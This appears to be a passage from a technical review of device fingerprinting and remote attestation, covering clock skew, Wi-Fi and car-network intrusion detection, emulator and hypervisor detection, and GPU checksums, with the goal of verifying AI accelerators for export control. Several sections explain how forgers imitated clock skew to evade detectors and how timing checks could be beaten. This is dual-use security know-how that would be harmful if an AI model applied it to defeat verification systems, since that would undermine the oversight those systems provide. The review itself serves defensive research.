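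Temperature also affects the verifier's own clock. When Murdoch ran a heavy program on the measuring computer, its temperature changed by about 5 °C and the measured skew varied between −1.8 and 1.4 ppm, although the remote machine had not changed. A verifier that compares measurements made months apart needs a temperature-controlled clock, or at least a second reference to check its own against.

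A device's response to temperature can also form part of its fingerprint. The angle at which a manufacturer cuts a crystal affects how it responds to heat, so two crystals that run at the same rate at 25 °C may run at different rates at 40 °C. In *Letting the Puss in Boots Sweat*, Lanze, Panchenko and colleagues (2014) proposed using how clock skew changes with temperature to detect fake Wi-Fi access points, which imitate a genuine network so that people connect to them. Murdoch's aim was instead to show that two addresses lead to the same machine.

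### Whether the clock and the work are in the same box

A verifier could adapt Murdoch's method to check that a device does its own calculations. The verifier would send the device heavy calculations at random times and measure its clock skew. If the skew changes with the load, the calculations are probably heating the device's clock crystal. If the device is secretly forwarding them to a chip in another country, its own crystal should stay cool.

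A matching clock skew is weaker evidence that a particular computer is doing the work when that computer is in a data centre rather than on a desk. Murdoch cites an experiment in which load on one rack-mounted computer warmed its neighbour by 3 °C, at least twice the change his downloads had caused. The match may therefore show only that the work is being done nearby. That could be enough for an export check, because computers in the same rack are in the same country.

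A bigger obstacle is that the holder of an accelerator receives the calculations and so knows exactly when the clock should change, whereas the owner of a hidden server didn't know that anyone was measuring its clock. The holder could keep the decoy busy with pointless work on the same schedule, or alter its timestamps by a few tenths of a ppm. Nobody faked the timing in Murdoch's experiments, so they didn't test how well such a forgery would work.

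A missing response is also hard to interpret. According to Murdoch, an operator can suppress it by running the processor at full load all the time, or by using an expensive crystal kept at a constant temperature in a small oven. An accelerator training a model may already be near full load, in which case the verifier would have to interrupt the training to see its clock cool.

In Murdoch's first trials, Linux's time synchronisation disguised a machine's constant clock skew but reacted too slowly to hide the changes in skew caused by load. An observer might therefore still be able to tell when a synchronised server is busy, even if its constant skew no longer identifies it, though this would need retesting on current systems.

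### The compute clock and the crystal behind it

A GPU's fast *compute clock* sets the pace of its calculations. A circuit on the chip produces this clock by multiplying the frequency of a slower reference clock, which comes from a crystal. If the multiplier is fixed, both clocks have the same skew. For example, if a nominally 25 MHz crystal runs 20 ppm fast and the circuit multiplies its frequency by 80, the compute clock is nominally 2,000 MHz and also runs 20 ppm fast.

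But the GPU continually changes its compute clock's multiplier to stay within its power and temperature limits. A step from 2,000 to 1,985 MHz is a change of 7,500 ppm, about 25,000 times the shift that Murdoch measured and far more than the usual difference between two crystals. A verifier that counted compute cycles over an hour would mostly be measuring the GPU's workload and cooling. The holder can also set the compute clock's limits with ordinary administration software.

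A counter that runs at a fixed rate from the crystal would be a better source. Murdoch noted that a program can compare two crystals in one computer, for instance by using the system clock to time how long the sound card takes to record a given number of samples. A program on the host could compare the host's crystal with the accelerator's in the same way, without network jitter, but the verifier would have to trust a host that the holder controls.

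Even an accurate result would identify the crystal, not the chip. The quartz crystal is a separate part, normally soldered to the circuit board, so someone willing to ship a smuggled accelerator abroad could first move its crystal to a decoy.

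## Wireless access points and vehicle controllers with imitated clocks

Kohno and colleagues fingerprinted computers whose owners weren't disguising them as other machines. Other researchers later proposed using clock skew to detect impostors, since a device is probably a fake if its clock runs at a different rate from that of the device it is identified as. They tried this on Wi-Fi networks and in cars, and in both cases someone then built an impostor with a matching clock.

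### Access points recognised by their beacons

A Wi-Fi access point, which connects nearby devices to a network, announces itself by broadcasting short messages called beacons, usually ten times a second. A fake access point can copy the real one's network name and hardware address, and nearby devices will choose whichever signal is stronger. Jana and Kasera proposed telling the two apart by their clocks, first in a 2008 conference paper and then in a 2010 paper of the same name, *On Fast and Accurate Detection of Unauthorized Wireless Access Points*.

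Clock skew is easier to measure from beacons than from TCP timestamps. Each beacon carries a timestamp from a timer that ticks every microsecond. The hardware writes the timestamp just before transmission, after any wait for a free radio channel, so the delay between the timestamp and the beacon's arrival barely varies. Jana and Kasera usually needed only 50 to 100 beacons and two to three minutes to measure a skew. They said the 2005 method took 30 minutes to an hour.

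Jana and Kasera measured 41 access points in three residential settings and also analysed recordings from a conference network. The largest residential group had 21 access points, with skews from 11.5 to 42.3 ppm. They treated skews more than 0.2 ppm apart as different, which let them separate all but one of the 210 pairs in this group. With a tolerance of 1 ppm, they would have confused ten pairs.

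The narrow tolerance works only if the verifier measures skew continuously. Temperature can shift a skew by about 1 ppm, but earlier studies that Jana and Kasera cite found shifts of no more than about 0.1 ppm within 1,000 seconds. Their verifier therefore measures each access point repeatedly and updates the stored skew after every match. When they measured eight access points on two different days, the skews differed by 0.34 to 1.25 ppm, so all eight would have failed a comparison with the earlier day's value. All the changes were in the same direction, which suggests that the measuring laptop's clock had changed.

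The verifier's clock also caused larger errors. When Jana and Kasera ran a laptop on battery instead of mains power, its operating system switched to another internal clock, and the measured skew of one access point jumped from −64 to 273 ppm. At the conference, three machines measured skews of about 35, 40 and 45 ppm for the same access point.

Arackaparambil, Bratus and colleagues (2010), in *On the Reliability of Wireless Fingerprinting using Clock Skews*, showed how to convert a skew from one verifier's clock to another's. If verifier A measures a skew of *s*ₐₓ for the access point and *s*ₐᵦ for verifier B, then B should measure

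*s*ᵦₓ = (*s*ₐₓ − *s*ₐᵦ) / (1 + *s*ₐᵦ) ≈ *s*ₐₓ − *s*ₐᵦ.

In one test, the difference between A's measurements of 16.77 and 10.48 ppm gave a predicted skew of 6.29 ppm for B, and B measured 6.38 ppm. A network operator could therefore publish skews measured against one accurate clock for other verifiers to use.

### A copied clock

Jana and Kasera tried to defeat their own method. They switched off an access point with a skew of −178.83 ppm and had a PC broadcast beacons with timestamps calculated to match it. The forged beacons had a measured skew of −35 ppm. The PC had to write each timestamp before its wireless card waited for the channel to be free. The length of that wait couldn't be predicted, so the timestamp didn't match the time of sending.

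They assumed that attackers had no special hardware for writing timestamps at the last moment. They argued that even with such hardware, calculating the false time would delay each beacon by a few microseconds, which a verifier could detect. They couldn't test this because no such hardware existed.

Arackaparambil and colleagues found that a forger can copy an access point's clock skew by joining it, without calculating anything. The Wi-Fi standard requires a device that joins an access point to keep setting its timer to the time in the access point's beacons. The device's timer therefore takes on the access point's skew, as do any beacons the device sends while posing as that access point. In four trials, the real access point's skew was between 16.79 and 16.82 ppm and the fake's was between 16.69 and 16.78 ppm. The two differed by at most 0.13 ppm in any trial, which is within Jana and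 Kasera's tolerance.

The fake access point has to receive the real one's beacons while it operates. Arackaparambil and colleagues extended its range with a relay, but the copies became less accurate, with clock skews that differed from the original by 0.28 to 1.06 ppm. A tolerance of 0.2 ppm would have exposed all four relayed copies.

Jana and Kasera had already measured nearly identical skews, 214.89 and 215.11 ppm, for two devices in a Wi-Fi network without an access point. Devices in such a network keep adjusting their timers to the fastest clock among them. Jana and Kasera treated the similarity as an obstacle to measurement and did not consider that an impostor could exploit it.

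### Jitter as second evidence

The fake access point's clock ran at the right average rate but not smoothly. Its readings jumped each time it reset its timer to the real access point's time, leaving dips in the plot of its lead over the verifier's clock. Arackaparambil and colleagues proposed two ways to detect these irregularities.

One check measures line-fitting error and takes little computation. The verifier fits a regression line to the plot and notes where it crosses the vertical axis. A smooth clock's line should cross near zero, because the clock's lead is zero at the first beacon. In the four trials without a relay, the real access point's line crossed within 0.53 microseconds of zero, while the fake's crossed between 1.10 and 2.13 microseconds away.

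The other is a measure of jitter, the average change in the clock's lead from one beacon to the next. If *y*ᵢ is the lead at beacon *i* and there are *n* beacons, it is

γ = (1/(*n* − 1)) Σ |*y*ᵢ₊₁ − *y*ᵢ|.

The table gives the average γ found at four beacon intervals. The last column is the change that steady drift alone would produce at a skew of 16.8 ppm. All values are in microseconds.

| Time between beacons | γ, real access point | γ, fake access point | Steady drift alone |
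|---|---|---|---|
| 25 ms | 0.50 | 3.10 | 0.42 |
| 50 ms | 0.84 | 3.34 | 0.84 |
| 100 ms | 1.71 | 3.11 | 1.68 |
| 200 ms | 3.43 | 3.88 | 3.36 |

At a beacon interval of 25 ms, the fake's γ was about six times the real access point's, but at 200 ms it was only 13% higher. Arackaparambil and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the interval as short as possible. But the last column suggests that much of this narrowing comes from γ itself, which includes steady drift as well as irregularity. Nearly all of the real access point's γ is drift. Subtracting the fitted line before calculating γ might keep the two distinguishable at longer intervals, though the paper doesn't test this.

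The evidence for jitter is promising but limited. The experiments used two access points and one type of wireless chip, each average in the table comes from four measurements, and the paper gives no false match rate. The fake was also built to match skew, not to hide jitter. Its irregularities came from the method used to copy the clock, and a forger with better hardware might produce a smoother copy.

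In a later review, *Device Fingerprinting in Wireless Networks*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2015) say that skew alone can't reliably expose a synchronised fake, and repeat the advice to use jitter and line-fitting error. Gopalakrishnan, Cekic and Madhow (2019), in *Robust Wireless Fingerprinting via Complex-Valued Neural Networks*, say only that these measures can mitigate spoofing. They also discuss another oscillator-based fingerprint, the small error in a transmitter's radio frequency. This error drifts over time, and an attacker who can manipulate the signal before transmission can easily change it.

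### Clock skew without timestamps

A car contains many small computers, called electronic control units or controllers, that operate parts such as the brakes and engine. Many cars connect them through a Controller Area Network (CAN), shared wiring on which every controller receives every message. Each message has a number that indicates its meaning and priority, but it doesn't include its sender or the time it was sent. An intruder who has taken over one controller and can silence another can use the first to send the second's messages at their usual rate. A monitor that only checks how often messages arrive will not detect the change.

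Cho and Shin (2016), in *Fingerprinting Electronic Control Units for Vehicle Intrusion Detection*, measured skew from the messages' arrival times instead. Most CAN messages repeat at a fixed interval, which the sender measures with its own clock. Suppose a controller sends a message every 100 ms and its clock runs 100 ppm slow. The messages will actually be 100.01 ms apart, and after 1,000 seconds they will be a tenth of a second behind schedule. If *T* is the intended interval, message *i* arrives at

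*a*ᵢ = *iT* + *O*ᵢ + *d*ᵢ + *n*ᵢ,

where *O*ᵢ is the accumulated clock error, *d*ᵢ is the delay on the network and *n*ᵢ is the rounding error in the receiver's clock.

*Cloaking the Clock* (Sagong, Ying and colleagues, 2017) describes Cho and Shin's calculation. The detector processes messages in batches of, for example, 20. It predicts each arrival from the average interval in the previous batch, then averages the differences between the actual and predicted times. It adds the absolute value of this average to a running total and fits a line to the total over time. The slope is its estimate of the skew, and the difference between the running total and the line is the identification error, *e*.

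A change of sender should make the identification error unusually large. The detector keeps the mean μ and standard deviation σ of past errors, and converts each new error to θ = (*e* − μ)/σ, the number of standard deviations from the mean. It then updates two sums, one for errors above the mean and one for errors below it:

- *L*⁺ becomes max(0, *L*⁺ + θ − κ)
- *L*⁻ becomes max(0, *L*⁻ − θ − κ)

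The detector raises an alarm if either sum exceeds a threshold Γ. Cho and Shin set both κ and Γ to 5. If a sum starts at zero, an error five standard deviations above the mean adds nothing, while two consecutive errors eight standard deviations above the mean add three each and trigger the alarm. The detector updates μ and σ only with errors smaller than three standard deviations, so large errors don't change its baseline.

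Two controllers may have similar skews, so Cho and Shin added a correlation check. Some pairs of messages from one controller tend to arrive early or late together. If the correlation between their timing falls below a threshold such as 0.8, the detector reports that the two messages no longer come from the same sender.

Cho and Shin tested the system on a prototype network and three real vehicles and reported a false-positive rate of 0.055%. They called it "invulnerable to attackers who use faked timestamps". That is narrowly true, because CAN messages have no timestamps to fake, but the sender still controls when each message is sent.

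### An intruder that keeps the right time

Sagong and colleagues used that freedom to imitate a controller's skew. On their prototype network of three small circuit boards, an intruder that made no adjustment changed the measured skew from −119 to 275 ppm and triggered the alarm. When the intruder lengthened its 100 ms interval by 40 microseconds, the measured skew stayed almost the same and the alarm was not triggered.

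They repeated the experiment on a 2016 Chevrolet Camaro, converted to a hybrid, whose 18 original controllers and one added by researchers sent at least 2,500 messages a second. Neither Cho and Shin's skew detector nor a stricter one designed by Sagong and colleagues detected the imitation in any trial on the prototype or the car. The car was parked, and the trials joined recorded attack messages to recorded normal traffic with a perfectly timed changeover. In a separate simulation with the car's data, Cho and Shin's detector still missed changeovers that were several milliseconds early or late.

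Sagong and colleagues designed their own detector because they found the original skew estimate inconsistent. For one message in a recording from a Toyota Camry, the estimate was 273 ppm with batches of 20 and 151 ppm with batches of 30, although a clock's rate can't depend on how an observer groups its messages. The inconsistency probably comes from the formula. The previous batch's average interval already includes the effect of the skew, so a constant skew largely cancels out of the differences. Much of what remains is noise, which accumulates because the original detector adds absolute values.

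The stricter detector compares arrivals with the intended interval and lets positive and negative differences cancel. When Sagong and colleagues varied the batch size, the standard deviation of its estimates was at most 1.1 ppm, compared with 29 to 117 ppm for the original detector.

They then measured how far an imitation could miss the target and still go undetected nearly every time. The table gives the full width of that range, converted to ppm.

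| Test | Duration of attack | Cho and Shin's detector | Stricter detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 40 s | 225 ppm | 115 ppm |
| Prototype | 120 s | 205 ppm | 25 ppm |
| Car | 40 s | about 20,500 ppm | 105 ppm |
| Car | 120 s | about 20,500 ppm | 30 ppm |

On the car, Cho and Shin's detector accepted such a wide range of skews that an intruder could apparently have evaded it without imitating the skew. Sagong and colleagues attribute this to the heavier message traffic, though they had also made the detector less sensitive on the car to avoid false alarms. The stricter detector became more effective over time because small errors in the imitated skew accumulate, but an intruder that matched the skew closely enough still went undetected.

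The correlation check failed for a different reason. When one message directly follows another, any irregularity in the timing affects both, so the two are highly correlated. An intruder can get the same correlation by sending its message directly after a genuine one, without sharing the other controller's clock. On the prototype, this attack succeeded in 98% to 100% of trials when the threshold kept false alarms to 5% or less. On the car, it succeeded in 95% to 96% of trials at a threshold of 0.8, and in 80% to 89% at the strictest threshold that caused no false alarms.

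The check also covers few messages, since 81% of the pairs of messages from the same controller that Sagong and colleagues examined on the car had a correlation below 0.6. A follow-up, *Shape of the Cloak* (2018), developed mathematical models that predict an imitation's chance of success from the properties of the intruder, the detector and the hardware. It again demonstrated the attack on a prototype and the Washington car.

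### Voltage instead of timing

Several later defences identify controllers by the electrical signals they put on the wires. Cho and Shin's *Viden* (2017) used voltage measurements to find which controller had mounted an attack. Foruhandeh and Man's SIMPLE (2019) can detect an attack from a single message. Its average equal error rate, the rate at which false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, was close to 0% in the laboratory and 0.8985% in vehicles. At the vehicle rate, SIMPLE would wrongly reject about 22 of the 2,500 messages sent each second on the Washington car. A practical system might therefore need several suspicious messages before it acted.

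*vProfile* (2021) reports that, on two production vehicles, more than 99.99% of its alarms were correct (precision) and it detected more than 99.99% of attacks (recall). But voltage fingerprints change with the environment, and Iosif, Popa and Groza say in *Efficient Voltage-based Intrusion Detection for in-Vehicle Networks* that an effective system has to update its stored fingerprints.

Voltage is harder to imitate through software timing alone, but to measure it, the verifier needs a sensor on the same wires as the device. A distant verifier can't measure the voltage because it receives only messages relayed by routers and other equipment.

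### Why skew is easy to imitate

Clock skew is a single number that changes slowly, and anyone who receives a device's messages can measure it. The device also controls either the timestamps in its messages, as on Wi-Fi, or when it sends them, as in the car. The crystal's natural rate is hard to change, but software can compensate for it in every message.

The holder of an AI accelerator would have an easier task than the attackers in these experiments, because the holder already has the genuine device. Neither the Wi-Fi scheme nor the vehicle scheme used fresh challenges.

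Jitter makes imitation harder because the forger has to control the timing of individual messages as well as their average rate. But the jitter that exposed the fake access point was a few microseconds, and the verifier was within radio range. Over the internet, variable network delays would hide jitter that small unless the verifier could filter out the delays.

### Fingerprints from whole distributions

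*GTID* (Radhakrishnan, Uluagac and Beyah, 2014) used more of the information in packet timing. Its system monitors wireless devices' traffic from the wired side of a local network, builds statistical fingerprints from it, and uses neural networks to recognise both individual devices and device types. The fingerprints differ because of the devices' hardware as well as their clock skews. *A framework for system fingerprinting*, a Georgia Tech thesis that describes GTID's development, used the times between packets to identify device types and tested the technique on a real campus network.

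The distribution of gaps between packets can distinguish devices that send at the same average rate. Suppose two devices each send a packet every 20 ms on average. One device's gaps are always close to 20 ms, while the other's alternate between 19 and 21 ms. Even if their clocks have the same skew, a histogram of the gaps has one peak for the first device and two for the second.

Uluagac, Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe GTID in *A Passive Technique for Fingerprinting Wireless Devices* (2013) as the first fingerprinting technique to demonstrate resilience under various attacker models. They also say it can recognise unregistered devices, and suggest using it to detect counterfeits. Imitating a distribution of gaps between packets should be harder than imitating a clock skew, because the forger has to reproduce the pattern of the gaps as well as their average. But the sender still controls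 when its packets leave, so a fast, steady machine can add delays to imitate an irregular one. The reverse is harder, because an irregular machine can't easily remove its own delays.

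## Timing tests for a real processor against an emulator

A computer's holder can't make it look faster than it is, though they can make it look slower by adding delays. *Establishing the Genuinity of Remote Computer Systems* (Kennell and Jamieson, 2003) uses this fact to tell a real processor from an emulator. Its test, Genuinity, gives a remote computer a calculation that the real processor can finish within a time limit. Kennell and Jamieson argued that an emulator can't finish it in time.

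In one example, an administrator has to decide whether several hundred borrowed computers may use her file server. She has never seen the computers and has no keys or registered fingerprints for them. She wants to know that each is a real machine running the operating system she expects, because anyone who controls an emulator can read and change whatever runs inside it.

### A checksum mixed with side effects

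A checksum is a number calculated from the contents of memory, so changing the contents should change the number. A correct checksum shows only that the computer has the right data, which an emulator could also have. Kennell and Jamieson therefore mixed the calculation's side effects on the processor into the checksum.

The main side effect in these tests comes from address translation. Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical locations. It keeps recent translations in a small table called the *translation lookaside buffer* (TLB). When an address isn't in the table (a miss), the processor has to look up the translation in memory and may overwrite an older entry. The processor's circuits compare an address with several entries at once, but an emulator has to do that work in software at every memory access, which takes many instructions.

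The simplest version of the checksum repeats two operations:

- *sum* becomes *sum* + the value at the next pseudorandom address
- *sum* becomes *sum* XOR the number of TLB misses so far

XORing the sum with the number of misses flips each binary digit of the sum where the miss count has a 1. If the sum is 100 and the next value is 7, the new sum is 107. With 5 misses, XOR turns 107 into 110. An emulator that counted 6 misses would get 109 and start the next step from the wrong number. Because addition and XOR alternate, a holder can't calculate the two parts separately and combine them at the end.

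The addresses come in pseudorandom order because reading memory from start to finish would cause one miss per page (a fixed-size block of memory), which anyone could predict without tracking the TLB. The verifier also makes each page appear at several virtual addresses, which lengthens the test and makes the misses harder to predict. A test then runs as follows:

1. The computer tells the verifier what processor it has and asks for a test.
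2. The verifier sends a new map of virtual addresses, and the computer installs it.
3. The verifier sends the checksum program and an encryption key, and starts its timer.
4. The computer runs the program with interrupts switched off and all working values inside the processor, so that nothing else disturbs the TLB.
5. The computer encrypts the checksum together with a random number and sends both back.
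6. The verifier accepts the computer if the checksum is correct and arrived in time.

The two sides then use the random number to set up an encrypted connection, which ensures that the verifier is still communicating with the machine that passed the test.

The verifier has to run the same test in advance to know the correct checksum. It can use a slow emulator, since it has no deadline, or a genuine machine of the same model. Kennell and Jamieson mostly used genuine machines.

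### Eighteen times the clock speed and still slower

Kennell and Jamieson made their trial hard by choosing an old processor as the genuine one and running the emulators on a much newer one. The genuine computer was on the same local network as the verifier. The table shows how long each took.

| What ran the test | Processor | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine computer | Pentium, 133 MHz | 7.93 s |
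| Emulator written for this one test | Pentium 4, 2.4 GHz | 10.72 s |
| Bochs 2.0, a general PC emulator | Pentium 4, 2.4 GHz | 18.53 s |

The Pentium 4's clock ran 18 times as fast as the Pentium's, yet the better emulator took 35% longer than the real Pentium, using about 24 clock ticks for each of the Pentium's. Both emulators also avoided work that a real cheat would have to do. Bochs skipped the instructions that read the processor's internal state, so it could not have produced the right checksum. Kennell and Jamieson wrote the other emulator by hand with full knowledge of the test, while a real cheat would first have to analyse a program it had never seen. They set the time limit at 10.72 seconds, the fastest emulator time.

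That limit would not have lasted, because an emulator on a 3.25 GHz Pentium 4 would have matched the genuine Pentium if its speed rose in proportion to the clock. Kennell and Jamieson accepted that a verifier must stop admitting old models as faster machines appear. They expected newer processors to be safer, because their TLBs and caches are more complex and no other machine is 18 times as fast. For the same reason, a leading AI accelerator should be harder to emulate fast enough than one several generations old.

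The margin of 2.79 seconds easily absorbs ordinary network delay, and a longer test would widen it. But this margin makes the test useless for measuring distance, because at 150 km for each spare millisecond, the processor could be about 420,000 km away. To locate a chip, a verifier would need a separate, much quicker exchange and some way to show that the same chip took part in both.

### A real processor running altered code

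Shankar, Chew and Tygar (2004), in *Side effects are not sufficient to authenticate software*, objected that a cheat could avoid the need for an emulator by running a slightly altered checksum program on a genuine processor of the right model. The altered program would have to conceal only its own changes, which takes much less work than imitating a whole processor. Once the verifier had accepted the checksum, the program could load any operating system.

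Kennell and Jamieson had declined to share their code, so Shankar and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description. They tested it on a 1.5 GHz Pentium 4 because they had no Pentium available. The unaltered program took 4.71 seconds and the altered one 6.38, or 35% longer, which was about the margin Genuinity allowed. For versions compiled differently, they put the slowdown at 42%, which would have exceeded the limit.

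A faster processor could make up for the extra running time. The checksum includes no measurement of time, so two processors with the same caches and TLB produce the same checksum even if one has a faster clock. Shankar and colleagues suggest that an attacker could claim to have a 2 GHz Pentium 4 while using a 3 GHz one. If speed rises in proportion to clock rate, a program that takes 42% longer at the same clock rate would finish about 5% sooner on the 3 GHz chip than the honest program on the 2 GHz chip.

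The holder could also forward the challenge to a genuine machine elsewhere. Shankar and colleagues imagine a company that charges people who cheat at online console games $2 a month for this service. The verifier can't make the test too expensive for such a company, since finding the right checksum costs the verifier at least as much.

Kennell and Jamieson (2004), in *An analysis of proposed attacks against genuinity tests*, replied that Shankar's team had attacked an incomplete test on the wrong processor. On the Pentium 4, the team had used only two sources of side effects, the counts of instruction TLB misses and of branches (jumps in the program). A real Pentium also lets a program inspect its instruction cache, and Kennell and Jamieson argued that this would have exposed the added code. Concealing the code would mean tracking the cache's state in software, which brings back the slowness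 of an emulator. The measured 35% also left out the time a cheat would need to analyse each new test and decide where to insert its code.

These are good objections to the experiment, and they leave open whether the attack would have worked against the original system. Shankar's team never had that system, and Kennell and Jamieson report no trial of the attack on a Pentium in their reply. Their response on forwarding is weaker. They say that a cheat would have to build the infrastructure that Shankar and colleagues describe, and they suggest encrypting a console's internal connections so that nobody could steal the session key. Neither the need to build that infrastructure nor the encryption would stop someone from passing a challenge to a willing accomplice.

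Shankar and colleagues also doubted that the method would work on newer processors. They found that Intel chips after the Pentium no longer let programs read the caches and TLB directly, and that the Pentium 4's count of executed instructions varied between runs, when even one wrong count among millions makes the checksum wrong. Kennell and Jamieson answered that a processor is a finite machine and will behave the same way each time it starts from exactly the same state, though they admitted that reaching that state takes some investigation.

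Kiperberg, in *Efficient Remote Authentication*, later adapted the method to computers whose operating system the verifier doesn't know in advance. Kennell himself (2008), in *A practical method for authentication of remote computer systems*, examined the deficiencies of the software method and used them to motivate a version with special hardware.

The dispute did less damage to the claim that matters for an accelerator check, that an emulator is too slow to pass, than to the claim about software. Shankar's altered program and suggested forwarding service both used a real processor, the service at least in its simpler form. Neither showed an emulator answering within the time limit. The holder can still use a real processor that is faster than the registered one or in another place.

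### Virtual machines and the instructions that give them away

A virtual machine is harder to detect by overall speed than an emulator because it runs most instructions directly on the real processor, at nearly full speed. The program that manages it, the *hypervisor*, intercepts only certain instructions, which become much slower.

The Black Hat Europe presentation *My Ticks Don't Lie* reports that an instruction that returns information about an Intel processor took about 300 clock cycles on the bare machine and about 3,000 under VirtualBox, a common hypervisor. A hypervisor can defeat a local measurement like this one by giving the program false clock readings, but it cannot control a distant verifier's clock. On a 3 GHz processor, the extra 2,700 cycles take 0.9 microseconds, which is far too little to detect across the internet, but a million repetitions would add 0.9 seconds.

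The verifier still needs to know how long the work should take. Sharifi, Salimi and colleagues (2013) ran benchmark programs and compared their times with stored times from a trusted physical machine in *VMM detection using privilege rings and benchmark execution times*. If the verifier doesn't know the processor model, it could compare the times of sensitive and ordinary instructions on the same machine. The hypervisor might slow down the ordinary instructions to restore the usual ratio, but the machine would then be about ten times too slow for any plausible processor model.

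Much of this research comes from the study of malicious software. *Detecting Hardware-Assisted Virtualization* explains that malware looks for signs of a virtual machine so that it can behave innocently while an analyst is watching. *Towards Sound Detection of Virtual Machines*, by Franklin, Luk and colleagues (2008), appeared in a book about botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Four of these researchers had worked on Pioneer, a 2005 system for checking a running operating system without special hardware.

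The blog post *Pioneer and Virtualization* (2005) argued that VMware's existing hypervisor showed Pioneer to be vulnerable, and that Pioneer's designers had dismissed this possibility because of unfounded assumptions about how modern hypervisors work. *Compatibility is Not Transparency*, by Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues, surveyed the differences between real and virtual hardware and concluded that an undetectable hypervisor is "fundamentally infeasible". These positions are compatible, because a hypervisor's designer may be able to beat one published test, but a verifier can switch among many differences and needs to find only one that the designer missed.

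Detecting virtualisation on the host would be weak evidence that an accelerator is emulated. Cloud companies routinely rent out real GPUs through virtual machines, so an honest data centre would often fail such a test. Testing for a shared clock, which exposed honeyd's imitation hosts, has the same limitation, since many legitimate virtual machines also run on one computer.

### SAGE and the fastest possible code

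*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) brought software checking to the A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. SAGE uses a timed checksum to establish that the GPU is running the intended code, and then protects the code, the data and the calculation. It needs no secret stored in the chip, which Ivanov and colleagues count as an advantage because attackers have extracted such secrets before. They also say that SAGE is already practical on GPUs that lack their own security hardware.

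A program can run a timed checksum over the memory that holds its own instructions. A cheat who alters those instructions has to add others that supply the original values whenever the checksum reads an altered part. If the unaltered program takes one second and the extra instructions add 5%, the verifier has to detect a delay of 50 milliseconds.

This works only if the GPU has no spare speed, so the verifier has to know the model and its highest possible clock speed. A chip that runs 5% faster than the verifier believes would hide the whole delay. This condition is hard to meet when the holder controls the cooling and the power supply and may own newer GPUs. Ivanov and colleagues designed SAGE to withstand malicious code on the GPU and the host processor, not an owner who secretly replaces the card.

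Jitter on the network link has to be much smaller than the delay that reveals cheating, or the verifier must lengthen the test until the delay stands out. But a longer test leaves more time to get help from another machine. SWATT, a timed checksum for small embedded devices, avoids this by requiring that the device can communicate only with the verifier, according to Shankar and colleagues. A verifier in the same server as a GPU might arrange something similar, but one across an ocean can't, because the GPU's holder runs the network at the far end.

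The hardest condition to check is that the checksum program is already as fast as it can be. If a holder finds a way to rewrite it that saves 8% of the running time, concealment that adds 5% fits within the time limit. The verifier can optimise the program by hand for one GPU model and invite experts to improve on it, but their failure wouldn't prove that no faster version exists. The verifier also has to repeat this work for each new GPU model.

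A test meant only to exclude an emulator can use a much looser time limit than one that must detect a few extra instructions, because the emulator would need many times as long to answer. An emulator running on ordinary server processors would miss the limit even with a slightly improved checksum program, since those processors have far less computing power than a data-centre GPU. To answer in time, the holder would probably need another powerful accelerator, which is the kind of chip the export rules are meant to track.

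A newer accelerator could pass as more than one older chip. Suppose the verifier challenges several registered chips at once, to stop one chip from answering for all of them, and allows 35% more time than a genuine chip needs. A substitute that runs the test twice as fast could answer two challenges in turn before the deadline. Mixing in the registered model's cache behaviour, as Genuinity did, would make this harder, because the newer chip would have to imitate the older one's caches in software. But a GPU runs thousands of threads in an order that can change from run to run, so the verifier would first have to find side effects that are the same on every run.

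Even then, every working A100 should return the same checksum. Kennell and Jamieson relied on such uniformity when they used one genuine computer to calculate the answers expected from others, and in their reply they agreed that Genuinity doesn't identify individual machines. They found some timing that varied, but used it only to generate random numbers. The test program read the processor's cycle counter 40 times during a run and combined the lowest digits into one number. In 99,778 runs on a single machine, only two of these numbers were repeats. Such readings vary too much between runs to serve as a fingerprint.

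## Identical computers told apart by processor timing

Kennell and Jamieson's test relied on every processor of one model giving the same result, so it could not use timing differences between individual machines. In *Clock Around the Clock*, Sanchez-Rola, Santos and Balzarotti (2018) tried to use such differences as a fingerprint. They timed each of thousands of runs of a short function on each computer and compared machines with identical hardware and software.

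### Two clocks and several layers of software

A function's running time is the number of processor cycles it needs divided by the processor's frequency. A function that needs 3,000 cycles takes 1 microsecond on a 3 GHz processor. If the processor's clock runs 50 ppm fast, the function finishes 50 picoseconds (millionths of a microsecond) sooner. A program can't detect this difference by counting processor cycles, because the count is 3,000 either way, so it needs a second clock. Sanchez-Rola and colleagues used the operating system's time functions, which they say rely on a different clock from the one that drives the processor.

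A function's running time varies from one run to the next. Its data may or may not be in the cache, another program may be sharing the processor core, and the operating system may change the processor's frequency or interrupt the run. A single time is therefore a poor fingerprint. But many runs give a distribution of times, and the most common values may stay the same on one machine but differ between machines.

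The function has to run long enough to measure but finish before the operating system interrupts it. String comparison, text-pattern searching and hashing all gave stable fingerprints on ten test machines. A slower encryption function did not, because interruptions often distorted its measured times.

A script on a web page has more software between it and the processor than a native program does, and the browser controls how precisely the script can read the time. Sanchez-Rola and colleagues chose a function that generates random numbers, partly because scripts can call it too. On Windows, both Chrome and Firefox pass the call almost directly to the operating system.

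### Perfect results from a program on the computer

The program requests random numbers in 1,000 different amounts and repeats the whole series 50 times, so a fingerprint consists of 50,000 times. To compare fingerprints A and B, it finds A's most common time for each amount and checks whether exactly the same time appears among B's 50 times for that amount. It then does the reverse. If it finds *M*₁ matches in one direction and *M*₂ in the other, the similarity is

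(*M*₁ + *M*₂) / 2,000.

With 700 matches one way and 900 the other, the similarity is 80%. The native version, a program installed on the computer, would classify this as the same machine because its threshold was 50%. The browser version would classify it as a different machine because the researchers required 100% there to allow for the coarser clock.

Researchers tested two groups of identical Windows 7 computers, one of 176 and one of 89, with software copied from a single disk image. They took three fingerprints of each computer, ten minutes apart. The native version of the fingerprinting method recognised every computer each time and never confused two of them.

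There were no false matches among the 19,316 possible pairs of computers in the two groups, but that result is still compatible with a false match rate of about 1.6 in 10,000, even if each pair counts as a separate test. At that rate, a search of 100,000 registered devices would produce about 15 wrong matches. Sanchez-Rola and colleagues accept that larger groups may contain matching computers. They argue that this hardly matters for software licences, because a cheat is unlikely to have tens of thousands of identical computers to try. However, the owner of a large data centre might have that many.

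The fingerprints also still worked when the processor was fully loaded, when its temperature was double the usual level of about 38 °C, and after gaps of one and two months. The researchers suggest that heat had no visible effect because it changed both clocks by similar amounts.

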